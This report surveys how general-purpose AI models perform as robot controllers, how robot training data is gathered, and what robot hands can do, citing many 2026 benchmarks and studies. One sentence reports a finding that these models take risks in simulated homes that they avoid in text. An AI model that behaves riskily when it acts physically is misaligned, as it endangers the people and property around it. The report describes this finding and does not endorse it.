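Success rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model completed every walking attempt. Those four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 21 of its 50 attempts at the other five tasks. Only five dishes ended up in the rack in all the models' 90 attempts at the dishwasher.

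Humanoid hardware can unload and reload a dishwasher, as Figure's Helix 02 did in its four-minute run. But Figure's robot has different hands and a policy trained on robot data. Laundry is hard because cloth changes shape when a hand touches it, so a position the model worked out from one image may be wrong by the time the fingers close.

The perfect walking results are also weak evidence that the models can keep a robot balanced, because they depend on which software moves the legs. When researchers at the robot maker Galbot asked GPT-6 Astra to generate a humanoid's detailed body movements itself, it never reached the goal in five attempts at an obstacle course. In an earlier trial on a four-legged robot, direct control needed 50 commands a second, and Astra kept the robot going for only five seconds, 机器之心 reports. General-purpose models are good at deciding where a robot should walk, but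 conventional or specially trained controllers still have to keep it upright.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, applies this division of work to a physical G1. It replaces the VLA with a library of ready-made skills: walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it. To open a drawer, the robot lines up with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards. The robot first explored a kitchen it had never seen, recording it from viewpoints that Astra chose. Astra used the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room, which let it keep track of objects that the camera could no longer see.

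In one video the robot gathers coffee bags on a kitchen island and throws away spoiled cartons. In another it fetches a person's medicine from a drawer out of view when the request comes. The researchers did not collect training data in that kitchen or train a new policy. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) points out that the footage is heavily sped up and that the work took a long time. The videos are good evidence that a general-purpose model can plan a multi-step chore in an unfamiliar room. Two demonstrations are too few to tell how often the model would succeed, and HomeBody can use only the skills that engineers have given it.

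### Grippers and fingers

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the Galbot researchers, also compares three ways of controlling a robot in simulation. Astra worked alone, π0.5 worked alone, or π0.5 proposed movements that Astra could accept or replace. Each method made 50 attempts at each set of ten tasks, except that the researchers calculated the π0.5 figure for RoboDojo from published results.

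| Test | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab: one arm, mostly picking and placing (success rate) | 98% | 92% | 36% |
| RoboDojo: two arms, including packing, building and folding (success rate) | 26% | 48% | 16% |
| Robot hands: lifting, hanging, inserting and stacking (score out of 100) | 17 | 62 | 44 |

On RoboLab, Astra did best by itself. π0.5 had not trained on those tasks, so its proposals were often poor and Astra spent effort correcting them. On RoboDojo, adding π0.5 nearly doubled Astra's success rate. Astra alone was still better at sorting objects, where the main difficulty is deciding what goes where, but the combination was far better at building a tower and folding clothes. For the RoboDojo comparison, the researchers deliberately included many tasks on which π0.5 had done badly, so π0.5 looks worse than it would on the full benchmark.

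With robot hands, Astra alone did much worse than π0.5. It scored 4 out of 100 at hanging up a mug, compared with 62 for π0.5 and 82 for the two combined. Astra sometimes closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away, or lifted with two fingers and lost its grip. In the combination, it supplied only about 12% of the movements, often after a missed grasp or a dropped object. A few well-chosen corrections therefore helped a lot, provided that a specialised policy could already roughly control the fingers.

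RoboColiseum's first report on general-purpose models, published on 20 October 2026, found a similar weakness, according to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28 and GPT-6 Astra 75.99, too small a difference to matter. The general-purpose models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

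The platform then added harder tasks, and Opus 5.5's overall score on the new set was only 11.77. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the table's results for three systems. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine partial progress with completion.

| Model | Precise fitting | Four types of robot | Whole body | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33.0 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 3.7 |
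| GPT-6 Astra | 23.6 | 12.4 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 16.8 |

General-purpose models led at precise fitting, such as plugging in cables and putting caps on pens. π0.5 led at tasks that required robot hands, such as using scissors and pulling a book from a full shelf. One likely reason is that fitting two parts together depends largely on seeing how they line up, while using fingers requires several contacts to work at once. Yin and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the VLAs had trained on 200 demonstrations of each task and the two groups ran under different limits. GPT-6.2 Astra is not on the list, so the best current model may do better. Even the leading scores in the table are low.

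General-purpose models do much better when they get examples and more time. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra studied each benchmark's training demonstrations, wrote notes and code from them, and could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. It succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on RoboDojo and 87.3% on DexJoCo, a benchmark for robot hands, where it adapted recorded hand movements. So general-purpose models can control robot fingers when they have a good example to adapt, but they are much worse at working out a grasp without one.

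At RoboDojo's standard step limit, Astra's success rate was only about a third as high as with the extra steps, and close to the 26.92% that Zhou and colleagues measured. Astra often noticed a failed grasp and recovered, so more steps gave it more chances to succeed. Failed attempts do no damage in simulation, but a real robot may break the glass on its first attempt. The joint team tried eight real robot set-ups and found that safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time prevented Astra from trying for longer. Good demonstrations were also expensive to collect.

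Other results from real robots are lower too. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could reliably do simple pick-and-place tasks without examples, but its overall success rate was 40%, and it failed some tasks every time. In simulated tasks that required exact angles and combined turning and moving, it succeeded in 11.1% of attempts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that general-purpose models also take risks in simulated homes that they avoid in text.

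### Playground's index

These tests use different robots, tasks and limits, which makes it hard to measure the rate of progress. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines many benchmarks into one rating called the Robot Intelligence Index. Every 400 points of lead multiplies a model's odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark by ten, so a lead of about 120 points doubles them.

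Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses Physical Intelligence's π0 as its baseline because π0 was the best-rated policy in October 2024. The leading policy's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months over two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. On 23 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2,051 and π0 about 1,250, which gives odds of roughly 100 to one in GPT-6.2 Astra's favor.

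A policy that finishes 12% of tasks may win nearly every comparison with one that finishes 10%, so those odds do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is 100 times as capable. Playground's figures for completed tasks are more useful to a buyer. The company has followed five benchmarks since January 2025 and measures the share of tasks on which the leading policy succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. That share took a year to rise from 17% to 25% in August 2026, then reached 43% in November.

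The best general-purpose model succeeds in about one in ten attempts at the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a version of RoboDojo with real robots. Including the time and money spent on failures, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees, or about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt.

Playground projects that if the pace since September lasts another year, the best model will complete about nine in ten of these tasks, with each success taking about three minutes and costing $12. All of the savings come from fewer failures, because the speed and price of an attempt stay the same. If progress returns to the two-year pace, the model will complete about a quarter of the tasks, with each success taking about 12 minutes and costing $46.

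The faster projection extends less than three months of data over a year. At one doubling every five weeks, the odds would double about ten times in that year, rising more than a thousandfold. In the year before the recent acceleration, they rose only 2.4-fold. About three-quarters of the increase in the top rating since August came within eight days, when two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, raised it by 281 points. These releases could be the start of a new trend, or a jump that takes a year to repeat.

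The projection also assumes that the hardest tasks will become solvable as average performance improves. The laundry scores in AA-Robotics-Sim are zero, so they provide no trend to extrapolate. However, a long plateau can end suddenly. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, and then the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months.

Playground invites developers to submit their models for evaluation, so it benefits from attention to its index. This is a reason for caution about the headline, though the article also openly reports the low success rate and high cost. Artificial Analysis also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second in its own test. The finding that general-purpose models improved sharply in November is fairly secure, but the five-week doubling time is much less certain.

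Even under the optimistic projection, controlling a robot directly with these models would cost far too much to compete with a worker on ordinary tasks. At $11.50 and three minutes per attempt, the model fees would come to $230 an hour.

### General ability or robot training

Nobody outside the AI labs knows why the newest models are so much better at controlling robots. Skills from coding and spatial reasoning may carry over. Playground believes the labs have started training their models specifically for robots.

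Playground's evidence partly supports both explanations. Across 21 language models, those with better scores on 13 coding benchmarks usually had higher robot ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This strong correlation fits the idea that general ability carries over, because these models control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. These gaps hardly changed when Playground also adjusted for general intelligence, using a separate index.

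Better coding alone also doesn't easily explain the gains in robot control between versions. GPT-6.2 Astra's average percentile on the coding benchmarks is 86, only seven points above GPT-6 Astra's, but its robot rating is 317 points higher. From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70.

Something beyond coding skill has helped OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models. It may be training on robot data, which OpenAI has a reason to do because it plans to build a humanoid, according to 机器之心. More training in 3D modelling, which OpenAI was already emphasising in September, could also improve a model's sense of where objects are. Better use of images or better recovery from mistakes could have helped too. The companies might also have trained on tasks that resemble public benchmarks, in which case the gains would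 carry over less well to a factory.

The cause affects how far the trend can go. If general ability is responsible, each new model should improve robots somewhat at no extra cost to robot makers. If robot training is responsible, further progress will depend on collecting more data, and may stay concentrated in the kinds of movement the data covers. The poor results with fingers fit either explanation, because text and images contain little information about contact and force.

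### Ways around the delay

In the Galbot study, Astra was far too slow to control a humanoid in real time. It needed 250 calls, averaging almost 40 seconds each, to control 30 seconds of motion. The researchers paused the simulation during each call, and the calls took about two hours and 46 minutes in total. The model would have to be more than 300 times as fast to keep up with a moving robot.

This design also raises costs, because AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data, and the model must reread much of its history before each decision. On RoboDojo, Astra alone used 1.132 billion tokens in 50 attempts, while Astra with π0.5 used 625 million. The joint research team estimates a price of about $1 per million tokens, since roughly 98% of them are repeated input, which is billed at a discount. At that price, Astra alone would cost about $87 per success in the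 Galbot test, and the combination about $26.

The simplest remedy is to wait for faster and cheaper general-purpose models. How much faster they need to be depends on the job. A robot must respond within a fraction of a second to keep its balance, but it has more time to pick up a box from a shelf because the box stays still. Galbot's pharmacy robot took about 40 seconds an item in May 2026, so a model that needed a few seconds for each of several movements could be fast enough for that work. It would struggle where objects or people move. When the joint team let the simulated world keep running while Astra reasoned, Astra's observations could be out of date before it acted.

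Developers could also use a large model to train a small one. The large model would attempt tasks in a simulation, which can pause while the model computes its next action, so its slowness would not spoil the recordings. A small policy could then learn from the successful attempts and run at full speed on the robot. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate training data and simulated environments. Galbot's researchers trained their version of π0.5 for robot hands on 100 demonstrations per task. At $26 per success, 100 recordings from Astra and π0.5 together would cost about $2,600, although that price comes from tasks with grippers. The method works best on tasks where the large model already succeeds, so it can't easily give the small model finger skills that the large one lacks. The recordings are also only as realistic as the simulation.

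Another option is to keep the general-purpose model as a planner and have a fast policy control the movements. How much this saves depends on how often the planner runs. In the Galbot study, Astra supplied only about 14% of the movements on RoboDojo, but it checked every proposal from π0.5, and most of those checks confirmed the proposal.

Adding a small model that detects the end of each step can reduce how often the general model is called. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a test of this design on RoboMME, a benchmark that requires a robot to remember where objects were or the order of a sequence. Astra chose each step, π0.5 carried it out, and the small model called Astra again when the step was finished. The system succeeded in 79% of attempts, about 35 percentage points above the best comparable published result. It averaged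 3.6 calls to Astra and 81 seconds per attempt. Because Astra is called so rarely, a mistake between calls may go unnoticed unless π0.5 or the small model detects it.

Researchers disagree about whether the planner will eventually take over completely. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could become very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything, because it is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra also has to run in a data centre, so a robot would still need a small local model in case its connection failed.

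A general-purpose planner directing a fast, specialised policy looks like the most practical of these designs for robots in paid work by 2028. The combination already does better than either part alone on several hard tests, and it does not require a 300-fold increase in speed. As general-purpose models improve, these robots would quickly get better at choosing what to do and noticing when something has gone wrong. Their skill at handling soft objects and using individual fingers would still depend mainly on the specialised policy, and therefore on its training data.

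## Can robots get enough training data?

Developers trained large language models on text that was already online. There was no comparable record of hand movements, so robot companies have had to make most of their own data. They can now teach a robot to do one chore, though imperfectly, with a few hours of examples. In August 2026, two companies announced models that could attempt new tasks after a single demonstration. Those models had already learned from a very large number of recordings, and nobody knows how many more are needed before robots can do varied work reliably.

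### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg, in the Science Robotics editorial *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images behind a current vision and language model. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in that time. The largest set of teleoperated robot data he knew of contained about one year of recordings, and many people and robots had spent most of a year making it. At that rate, robots would take about 100,000 years to match the language models' data.

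Goldberg's calculation assumes that a robot needs about as many hours of data as a language model, and that companies keep collecting at the 2025 rate. He did not mean it as a forecast. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he told UC Berkeley News that he did not expect humanoid surgeons or butlers within ten years. The Robot Report republished the interview.

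The assumption about the rate proved wrong within months. According to *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), the startup Generalist had trained a model on more than 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of manipulation data by November 2025. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, a data supplier, collected more than 100,000 hours in under a year. Much of Generalist's data probably shows people using hand-held grippers, since the data for its next model included no robot recordings. Goldberg counted only video paired with a robot's own motion commands, which would exclude such data.

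If the largest collection grows tenfold every year from Generalist's 31 years, it will reach 100,000 years in mid-2029, or in 2033 if it only triples each year.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get robots working, then letting them collect data on the job. Engineers would split a task into modules, such as locating a package, planning the arm's path and checking the grip, and use learned models only where they help. They can test and repair each module separately, so the robot becomes reliable enough to sell before anyone has the data for a fully learned policy. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a package-sorting company he co-founded. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when they do. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data.

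Ambi's 22 years of data is a large amount, but it covers the narrow task of sorting packages. Ambi also used it to teach its machines to stack packages, which is a different skill. Goldberg expects robots to spread to similar tasks in this way, but the package data contains very little about a task as different as folding a shirt.

### Closing the gap with a fleet

One hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. The table shows how long different fleets would take to record that much if every robot ran for 16 hours a day.

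| Fleet | Hours recorded per day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 robots, the low end of Tesla's planned Optimus Academy | 160,000 | 15 years |
| 38,000 robots, about as many humanoids as manufacturers shipped in the first nine months of 2026 | 608,000 | 4 years |
| 1 million robots, a year's output at Tesla's target capacity | 16 million | 55 days |

A million robots would almost solve the problem, but customers are unlikely to buy that many before the robots can do useful work. A company could fund the data collection itself. If every hour of data needed an operator earning $20, wages alone would come to about $17.5 billion. Robots that work unaided would avoid that cost, but they would mostly record tasks they can already do.

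An hour of robot data may also be more or less useful than an hour of reading. It may be less useful because it is repetitive. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and the five-hundredth towel adds little to the first 499. Most pages of text, by contrast, differ from one another. Goldberg thinks robots will need even more data than language models because physical tasks are more complex.

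An hour of data could also be worth more, partly because video contains far more raw information than text. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* cites Yann LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models. Four years is only 35,000 hours, including sleep, although evolution gave the child a head start. Robots have a head start too. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Benjie Holson points out that a vision-language-action model (VLA) has already learned what a teapot is from text and images before training on any robot data. The figure of 877 million hours therefore measures how much text there is, and is only a loose guide to how much data robots need.

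### Where the data comes from

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images and the robot's exact joint movements | Usually force and touch |
| Hand-held grippers | Camera images and the path of a gripper that a person holds | The robot's own arm, and usually touch |
| Head-mounted cameras | A first-person view, from which software estimates hand positions | Force, touch and any fingers hidden from view |
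| Internet video | People doing almost every kind of manual task | Exact movement in three dimensions, force and touch |
| Simulation | Everything the program calculates, including forces | True friction and the way real materials deform |
| Practice by real robots | The robot's own attempts and their results | Anything the robot never tries |

No source of training data is best in every respect. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* rates teleoperation high for closeness to the robot but low for variety and ease of collecting more. It gives first-person video the opposite ratings and hand-held grippers a moderate rating on all three. Skild also says it spends three dollars checking data for every dollar it spends collecting it.

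**Teleoperation** is expensive because eight hours of an operator's work produce at most eight hours of data. The lack of touch data has mattered less than many roboticists expected. Holson thought that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. A wrist camera sees the rubber fingertips bend and the bread flatten under the knife, and the policy can learn to judge force from those images. This weakens Rodney Brooks's argument about touch for tasks where a camera can see the contact. Holson says nobody yet knows how a robot will find keys in a pocket, where a camera can't see them.

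**Hand-held grippers** let people collect most of the training data without a robot. A person uses a pair of grippers to do tasks in a home or factory, and the recordings resemble what a robot with similar grippers would see and do. Generalist AI used no robot data in the initial training (pretraining) of GEN-1, its April 2026 model. It then needed only about an hour of robot data for each published result. The company says GEN-1 could exceed 99% success after further training on a task. The method suits robots with simple grippers better than robots with fingers.

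**Head-mounted cameras** capture fingers as well. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Nvidia, pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, factories and other places. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The model was then trained on about 50 hours of people and only four hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints, which helped it connect human movements to the robot's. Finally, it was trained on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task, such as separating one card from a deck or moving liquid with a syringe. Pretraining on people and then on the matched recordings raised the average success rate by 54% over a model without either stage.

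**Internet video** is the largest source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of the data gap he describes. He argues that software cannot recover finger movements from flat images precisely enough to train robots. The Nvidia study weakens that objection, because the robot improved even though the estimates of hand position were noisy. But the study's head-mounted cameras kept the hands in view, while a cooking video may cut away or show the cook from across the room. No one has yet published a comparable result for robot hands using YouTube video.

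**Simulation** is cheap to repeat once built, but Goldberg considers it unreliable for hands because contact depends on tiny details of friction and shape. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. A newer use of simulation avoids part of this problem. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes showing a model a simulated demonstration, then having it perform the task on a real robot. The simulation only had to show what to do, because the model had already learned about contact from real recordings.

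**Practice by real robots** uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trying a task and receiving a score. Macesanu and colleagues explain that in Recap, Physical Intelligence's method, a second model estimates how many steps remain until success. If a movement shortens that estimate more than expected, the policy learns to favour it. The robot can then become faster and more reliable than the human demonstrations it learned from. Practice also wears out parts, breaks objects and requires people to reset the scene. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that data from this practice helped one general policy match separate specialist policies at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

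### Measured scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes with the amount of data. Language-model developers used such laws to justify spending more on training, and robot companies would like to do the same. Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video and measured how well each predicted hand movements in video it had not seen. The prediction error closely followed this formula, where *a* and *b* are constants:

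error = *a* − *b* × log₂(hours)

Each doubling of the data therefore reduces the error by the same amount, *b*. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as many extra hours. The robots' average task score, which includes credit for partial completion, also rose with each increase in data, starting from 0.30 at 1,000 hours.

Other groups have since found similar patterns. *Motus2* (2026) found the same relationship as video from paired cameras increased from 2,000 to 20,000 hours. In *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026), a twentyfold increase in human data cut the prediction error by 35.5% on one set of test recordings and 40.6% on another. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tested four real tasks that required dexterity, with 20 attempts at each. With the amount of robot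 data fixed, the success rate rose with every increase in human data, up to 7,831 hours.

These results are good evidence that more human video will keep helping for a while. They are much weaker evidence about data on Goldberg's scale. Nvidia's measurements cover a little over four doublings, and going from 20,000 to 877 million hours would take over 15 more. The error can't fall below zero, so the straight-line trend must eventually flatten. And a robot whose model predicts hand movements well may still drop things.

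Similarly, in Holson's experience, each step towards generalisation, such as handling a different sock on a different table, seems to need about ten times as much data.

More data may also fail to improve some models. Generalist found that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters stopped learning from new data, while larger ones kept improving. That threshold may apply only to Generalist's design, because π0.7 generalises fairly well with fewer than 5 billion parameters, according to figures in The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that human video improved their robots only after the models had learned from sufficiently varied robot data. Cheap human video may therefore reduce the need for robot data without removing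 it.

### The Humanoid Olympics

Physical Intelligence's attempts at Holson's list of 15 chores show what a specialised model can do with a small amount of new data. For most of the tasks it attempted, the company trained its existing model further on under nine hours of new examples. It collected 176 examples for the sock task, an average of one every 2.7 minutes. The robot's average success rate was 52%, or 72% with credit for partial progress, according to the company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

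Holson's interview credits the company with 11 tasks instead of the usual ten. The extra task appears to be peeling an orange, which the company did not count because the robot could do it only with a metal tool, against the rules. The robot could not turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. More data would not have solved either problem. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era said its robot had peeled an orange by hand and had learned the sock task from a 32% smaller sample, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). The report gives no success rates.

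Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision and language model that had no earlier robot training on the same examples. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. So eight hours of sock data were enough only because the robot had already learned a great deal about handling objects.

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take up to a year and a half, and the results made him more optimistic. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. But he still thinks the step from a laboratory video to a reliable product will be slow.

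### Newer models and unfamiliar homes

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, can combine skills in ways that its training data did not show. It folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had no recordings of those arms folding anything. Its success rate matched that of expert operators using the arms for laundry for the first time. The operators had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience.

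The robot needed more help to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained a planner on those spoken instructions, and the robot got better at doing the task on its own, without new teleoperation. Coaching a robot in words takes much less work than steering its arms, but it works only if the robot already has the basic movements. The company searched the training data and found just two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public data set.

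Homes are a harder test because no two are alike. Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0.5, did household tasks in homes that were not in its training data, but the company described it as far from perfect. Figure has published results for its Helix 2.5 system, which tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. It finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Salvador (2026), *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in 9%.

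That comparison is some of the best evidence that human data helps robots cope with new places. Making a bed is also on Holson's second, harder list, which nobody was known to have succeeded at by the start of that month. But Figure ran the test itself, and a household robot that leaves 44% of its chores unfinished would need somebody at home to finish them.

Paying customers still supply their own training examples. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced a service for other robot companies in October, describes customers uploading data and training a model further before they use it. One partner, Weave, has robots that fold laundry with help from remote staff, and Physical Intelligence has included Weave's recordings in its general training. This is close to Goldberg's remedy, but a learned policy does the folding instead of conventional software.

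### Learning from one demonstration

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a user shows the model a question and its answer, and the model answers the next question in the same style. Generalist and Skild announced robot versions of in-context learning within about two weeks of each other in August 2026.

Generalist's GEN-1.5 can hold 30 seconds of camera images, movements and other sensor data in its memory. An engineer adds a 3-to-12-second recording of a task to this memory as a prompt, and the robot attempts the task. On ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. Brief further training on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, raised that to 83%. Generalist says that the tasks are short and simple, and that skills learned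 from a prompt are more brittle than trained ones.

Skild's S1 works from a video of a person and attempts much longer tasks. In one test, the team filmed someone potting a plant, and S1 began the task 11 minutes after filming started. Skild also shows S1 making pancakes and coffee, in tasks lasting up to ten minutes. On tasks missing from its training data, S1 succeeded at 66% of steps, while a similar model that received only a written instruction succeeded at 9%. Both had trained on 100,000 hours of data.

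The 66% is the success rate per step, and people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. At that rate, a robot would complete a ten-step task without a mistake in about 1.6% of attempts (0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016), assuming errors are independent. S1 sometimes recovers from its own mistakes, so it may do better in practice, but Skild has not published how often it completes a whole task unaided.

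Skild also found that an ordinary VLA needs about 380 demonstrations to do as well as S1 does with one. With 2,000 demonstrations, the VLA reached 86% and clearly beat S1. A single demonstration thus gets a mediocre result quickly, but a factory that wants a reliable robot still has reason to collect thousands.

Neither company tested its model over a full shift or compared its speed with a worker's. It is also hard to know how new the tasks were to the models. Generalist did not check its ten tasks against its training data in advance, and it describes learning from a few seconds of data as "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Skild found that S1 still worked when the team moved or replaced objects, but did much worse when a new layout required the opposite arm from the one in the video.

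The closest academic test used far less data and got weaker results. Macesanu and colleagues trained their system on seven hours of their own recordings, and it raised π0.5's success rate on new tasks to only 23.8%. They gave the system ten demonstrations of each new task, and most of the benefit came from the first five.

### Whether the gap still matters

Skild and Generalist think the cost of teaching a robot a new task will become negligible. They expect a company to collect a large and varied data set once, after which customers only have to show the robot what to do. The data would serve a different purpose but would still be necessary. Skild's results improved as it increased its training data from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. With only 1,000 hours, written instructions worked better than a demonstration on familiar tasks (53% against 43%).

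General-purpose models challenge Goldberg's argument more strongly, because they may need far less robot data. Physical Intelligence argued in December 2025 that text cannot teach physical skills, since people rarely write down how to move an arm and could not describe it well if they tried. That argument underestimates how much a model can learn about movement from other kinds of data, as GPT-6 Astra's success at picking and placing objects has since shown. However, OpenAI may have included robot recordings in Astra's training data, so this success does not prove that a model can do without them.

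Examples in a prompt have not reliably fixed the weaknesses that remain. Macesanu and colleagues had Astra control a real robot with and without the ten demonstrations that had helped π0.5. Either way, it put a square on a peg in one of five attempts and never finished sorting a set of items. Astra correctly identified what to do but chose poor grasps and was slow. Five attempts are very few, and Astra did much better in simulation when it had more examples and more time. The researchers suggest that it might learn more from its own attempts in the same room, with feedback on what went wrong. Those attempts would also provide robot data, though the robot would collect it on the spot.

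For narrow jobs, the gap already matters little. If a demonstration takes 2.7 minutes, as with the socks, an operator can record 2,000 of them in about 90 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, that costs $1,800 in wages, a small part of the price of installing a robot. For a robot that must work in any home, Holson's rule implies that each kind of task needs 900 hours of data for the first step towards generalisation and 9,000 for the next, unless skills carry over between tasks. Results from π0.7 and Helix 2.5 suggest that they partly do. Whether companies need thousands of years of data or far less will depend largely on how far skills also carry over to tasks that involve soft objects and contacts that a camera can't see.

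## Are hands, motors and batteries good enough?

The best humanoid bodies of 2026 can do many manual tasks once, but doing them for a whole shift, day after day, is harder because fingertips wear out, motors overheat and batteries run down. Better AI can help engineers with these problems, but a software update can't repair damaged parts.

### Hands compared with a person's

A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom and about 17,000 touch receptors. It can pick up an egg or lift a 20-pound (9 kg) bag of dog food, as Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* points out. Some robot hands match the human hand on a single measure, and a few have 27 degrees of freedom. But as Newman (2026) argues in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, none comes close to its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

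The table compares six robot hands with a person's. The figures for Honda's hand come from Honda, and the other robot figures come from *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field. For robots, the second column counts only joints that move independently. One newton (N) is about the weight of 100 g. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Strength | Touch | Weight | Price | Claimed life |
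|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 24 | Lifts a 9 kg bag | About 17,000 receptors | About 400 g | – | Skin heals |
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | – | Pro version only | 620 g | $6,500 | – |
| Wuji Hand | 20 | 15 N at a fingertip | – | Under 600 g | $16,000 | Over 300,000 cycles |
| DexHand021 Pro | 22 | 50 N | Whole palm | – | – | Over 300,000 cycles |
| Honda | – | 50 N at a fingertip for 150 seconds | 288 channels, plus force sensors in the fingertips | – | – | Over 450,000 cycles |
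| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 | – | Optional | 4.3 kg with forearm | Over $100,000 | – |
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | Over 3 kg per finger | – | – | $930 | – |

Nearly all of these figures are makers' claims. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) compared 33 hands and found only six with figures from peer-reviewed papers that explain the test. "Fingertip force" covered six different measurements, including a pinch between two fingers and the pull needed to force a bent finger open. The 50 N and 15 N in the table may therefore not be comparable.

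Makers also count joints in different ways. The Pisa/IIT SoftHand has 19 joints but only one motor, so its fingers can only move together. It can hold a bottle but cannot turn a key between its fingers.

More independent joints, or degrees of freedom, help a robot hand grasp, up to a point. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved stable grasps 15–38% more often than hands with six to 15. Beyond 23, extra joints added little. Xiaomi's own hand has 21, so the study supports its design, but other makers have also settled on 20 to 22.

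Researchers used to test a hand by checking how many of 33 standard human grasps it could form. Pei notes that even cheap hands now form all of them, so researchers no longer learn much from the test. One low-cost hand forms all 33 with an average fingertip force of only 2.14 N, about enough to hold up a large apple.

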